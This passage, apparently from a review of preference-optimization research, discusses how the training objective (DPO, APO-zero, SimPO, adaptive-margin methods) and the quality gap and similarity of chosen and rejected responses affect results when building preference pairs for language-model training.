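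The training objective also matters. Nearly all of these comparisons used DPO, which can lower the probability of the preferred response when the two responses are similar. Dissimilar pairs may have worked better partly because of DPO, since CLAIR's revisions beat ordinary on-policy pairs by a clear margin only with APO-zero. But changing the objective doesn't make every selection rule work. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, also did worse when trained on the best and worst of 400 samples (44.6) than earlier work had reported for the best and worst of five (53.7).

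DPO also ignores the size of the gap between two responses, applying the same loss to slight and strong preferences. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) instead require the model to favor the preferred response by a larger margin when the preference is stronger. Annotators judge which of two preferences is stronger, and the model's current margin on the weaker one becomes the minimum for the stronger one. The team found that a model could write worse answers if it learned to classify more weak preferences correctly at the expense of strong ones. With plain DPO, discarding pairs with small gaps may help by preventing this. Discarding them might be less necessary with an objective that accounts for preference strength.

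The quality gap between two responses and the distance between them usually change together. Pairing the best response with the worst gives two answers that differ in quality and probably in much else, while choosing similar answers tends to narrow the quality gap. *AIR* controlled the quality gap but didn't measure distance, and *REAL* sorted pairs by similarity without holding the quality gap or the error rate fixed.

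Cai and colleagues came closest to separating them. From eight failed programs by the same model, they chose as the rejected answer either one to which the student assigned a high probability or one to which it assigned a low probability. They kept a prompt only if the two programs passed the same share of tests and had nearly the same length. The low-probability programs gave better results for every source, by up to 1.3 points. Nobody has yet run a similar experiment that varies how much text the two answers in a pair share.
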